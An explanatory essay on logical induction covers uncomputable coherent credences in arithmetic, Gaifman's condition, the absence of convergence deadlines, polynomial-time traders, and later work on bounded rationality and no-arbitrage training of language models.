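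The limit itself is out of reach for any computer. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that credences which obey the probability axioms and respect all proofs in arithmetic cannot be computable. The best available are credences that a computer can approach by endless revision. (The dogmatic computer that believes in only one object is no exception, since arithmetic needs infinitely many numbers.)

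In 1964 Gaifman proposed that credence in "every number has this property" should equal the limit of the credences in "the first *n* numbers have it" as *n* grows. A good reasoner might want to satisfy this condition, but even an inductor's limiting credences do not. Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent credences in arithmetic that satisfy it must be 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood, and no computer can approach those credences even by endless revision. So an inductor may become certain of each instance of a true generalization without ever approaching certainty about the generalization.

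### Guarantees without a deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It searches for prices by brute force and must imitate more traders each day. Nobody can make it work on one chosen sentence, so it wouldn't help Eve decide whether a digit is worth $5 of computing. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles successful methods that combine the advice of many experts. By that comparison, the algorithm's slowness is not an objection to the criterion.

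The lack of a deadline is more serious, because it affects every inductor. Suppose that for any sentence and margin of error, we could calculate a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then run two searches side by side for any given sentence.

1. Look for a proof. If the sentence is a theorem, this search will succeed.
2. Look for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the price is too low. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so this search will succeed.

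If we could calculate such deadlines, we could determine whether a sentence was a theorem. Church and Turing's result rules that out for arithmetic, so nobody can calculate them. The theorems about patterns have a similar gap. They guarantee that the price on day *n* will be nearly right for all large enough *n*, but they don't give a bound on how large *n* must be.

Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads is usually within one percentage point of a half. Mercier and colleagues contrast this with credences that a computer can only approach by endless revision. An inductor's limiting prices are of this kind. The calculation doesn't show at any finite stage how close it is to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here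 is as good as a mile". This is fair as a criticism of the guarantees, since the theorems give no reason to expect an inductor's prices to be good after a year, but it doesn't show that the prices would be poor.

### Is it rational to be hard to exploit?

Ramsey and Skyrms defended coherence by treating a sure loss as a symptom of valuing one thing in two ways, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues defend their criterion mainly by what follows from it. They list seventeen things that others have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, and find that this one requirement yields most of them. They conclude that it captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning", a modest and plausible claim.

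The theory drops the assumption of logical omniscience but keeps the package principle and the link between belief and price. If Clara follows Schmeidler's rule, she would still reject the package principle and decline the whole set of trades from the first day onward.

The choice of polynomial time is also partly a convention. A rule that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although nobody could carry it out even on day 2. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this class of traders for mathematical convenience, and say that the same method would work with faster and simpler traders, though the resulting prices would have fewer good properties. A reasoner's rationality therefore depends on which traders we allow. The algorithm also has to imitate all of these traders, so it needs far more computing power than any one of them. This makes the criterion an odd standard for people, who would need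 more computing power than every trader to be sure of meeting it.

Logical induction doesn't help Hana either because, like the standard theory, it doesn't allow for evidence that a correct proof is unreliable. The deductive process never removes a sentence from its list, so an inductor has to approach certainty about every sentence on it. Learning that somebody had drugged the person who wrote the proofs could not justify lasting doubt about any of those sentences.

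### Later work

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) address the missing account of decisions. Their agent faces a sequence of choices, including bets on digits of π. Roughly, they call it rational if it tests each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that reliably yield the high rewards they predict. Eve, for example, might test the hypothesis that buying tickets at 8 cents earns 2 cents on average. She would try it now and then, and keep using it if she earned that much. This brings the theory closer to how people learn from experience, but again, no finite record can satisfy or violate the requirement to test a hypothesis infinitely often.

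*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests a use for logical induction in games between computer programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a fixed budget that its opponent will cooperate. A failed proof search gives it no information about how likely cooperation is. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search continued.

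Other recent work gives up guarantees about the limit and looks for incoherence that a bettor can exploit now. Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models so that bettors with limited computing power cannot exploit them, and presents this resistance as a definition of understanding. Earlier researchers had computed Dutch books against language models only to measure their incoherence. Looking for losses to particular bettors avoids the problem of deadlines, since such losses show up at once. But a coherent model can still be badly wrong. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) repeats a related warning about tests that use no correct answers. Coherent behaviour can serve any objective, so these tests do not reveal which one it serves.
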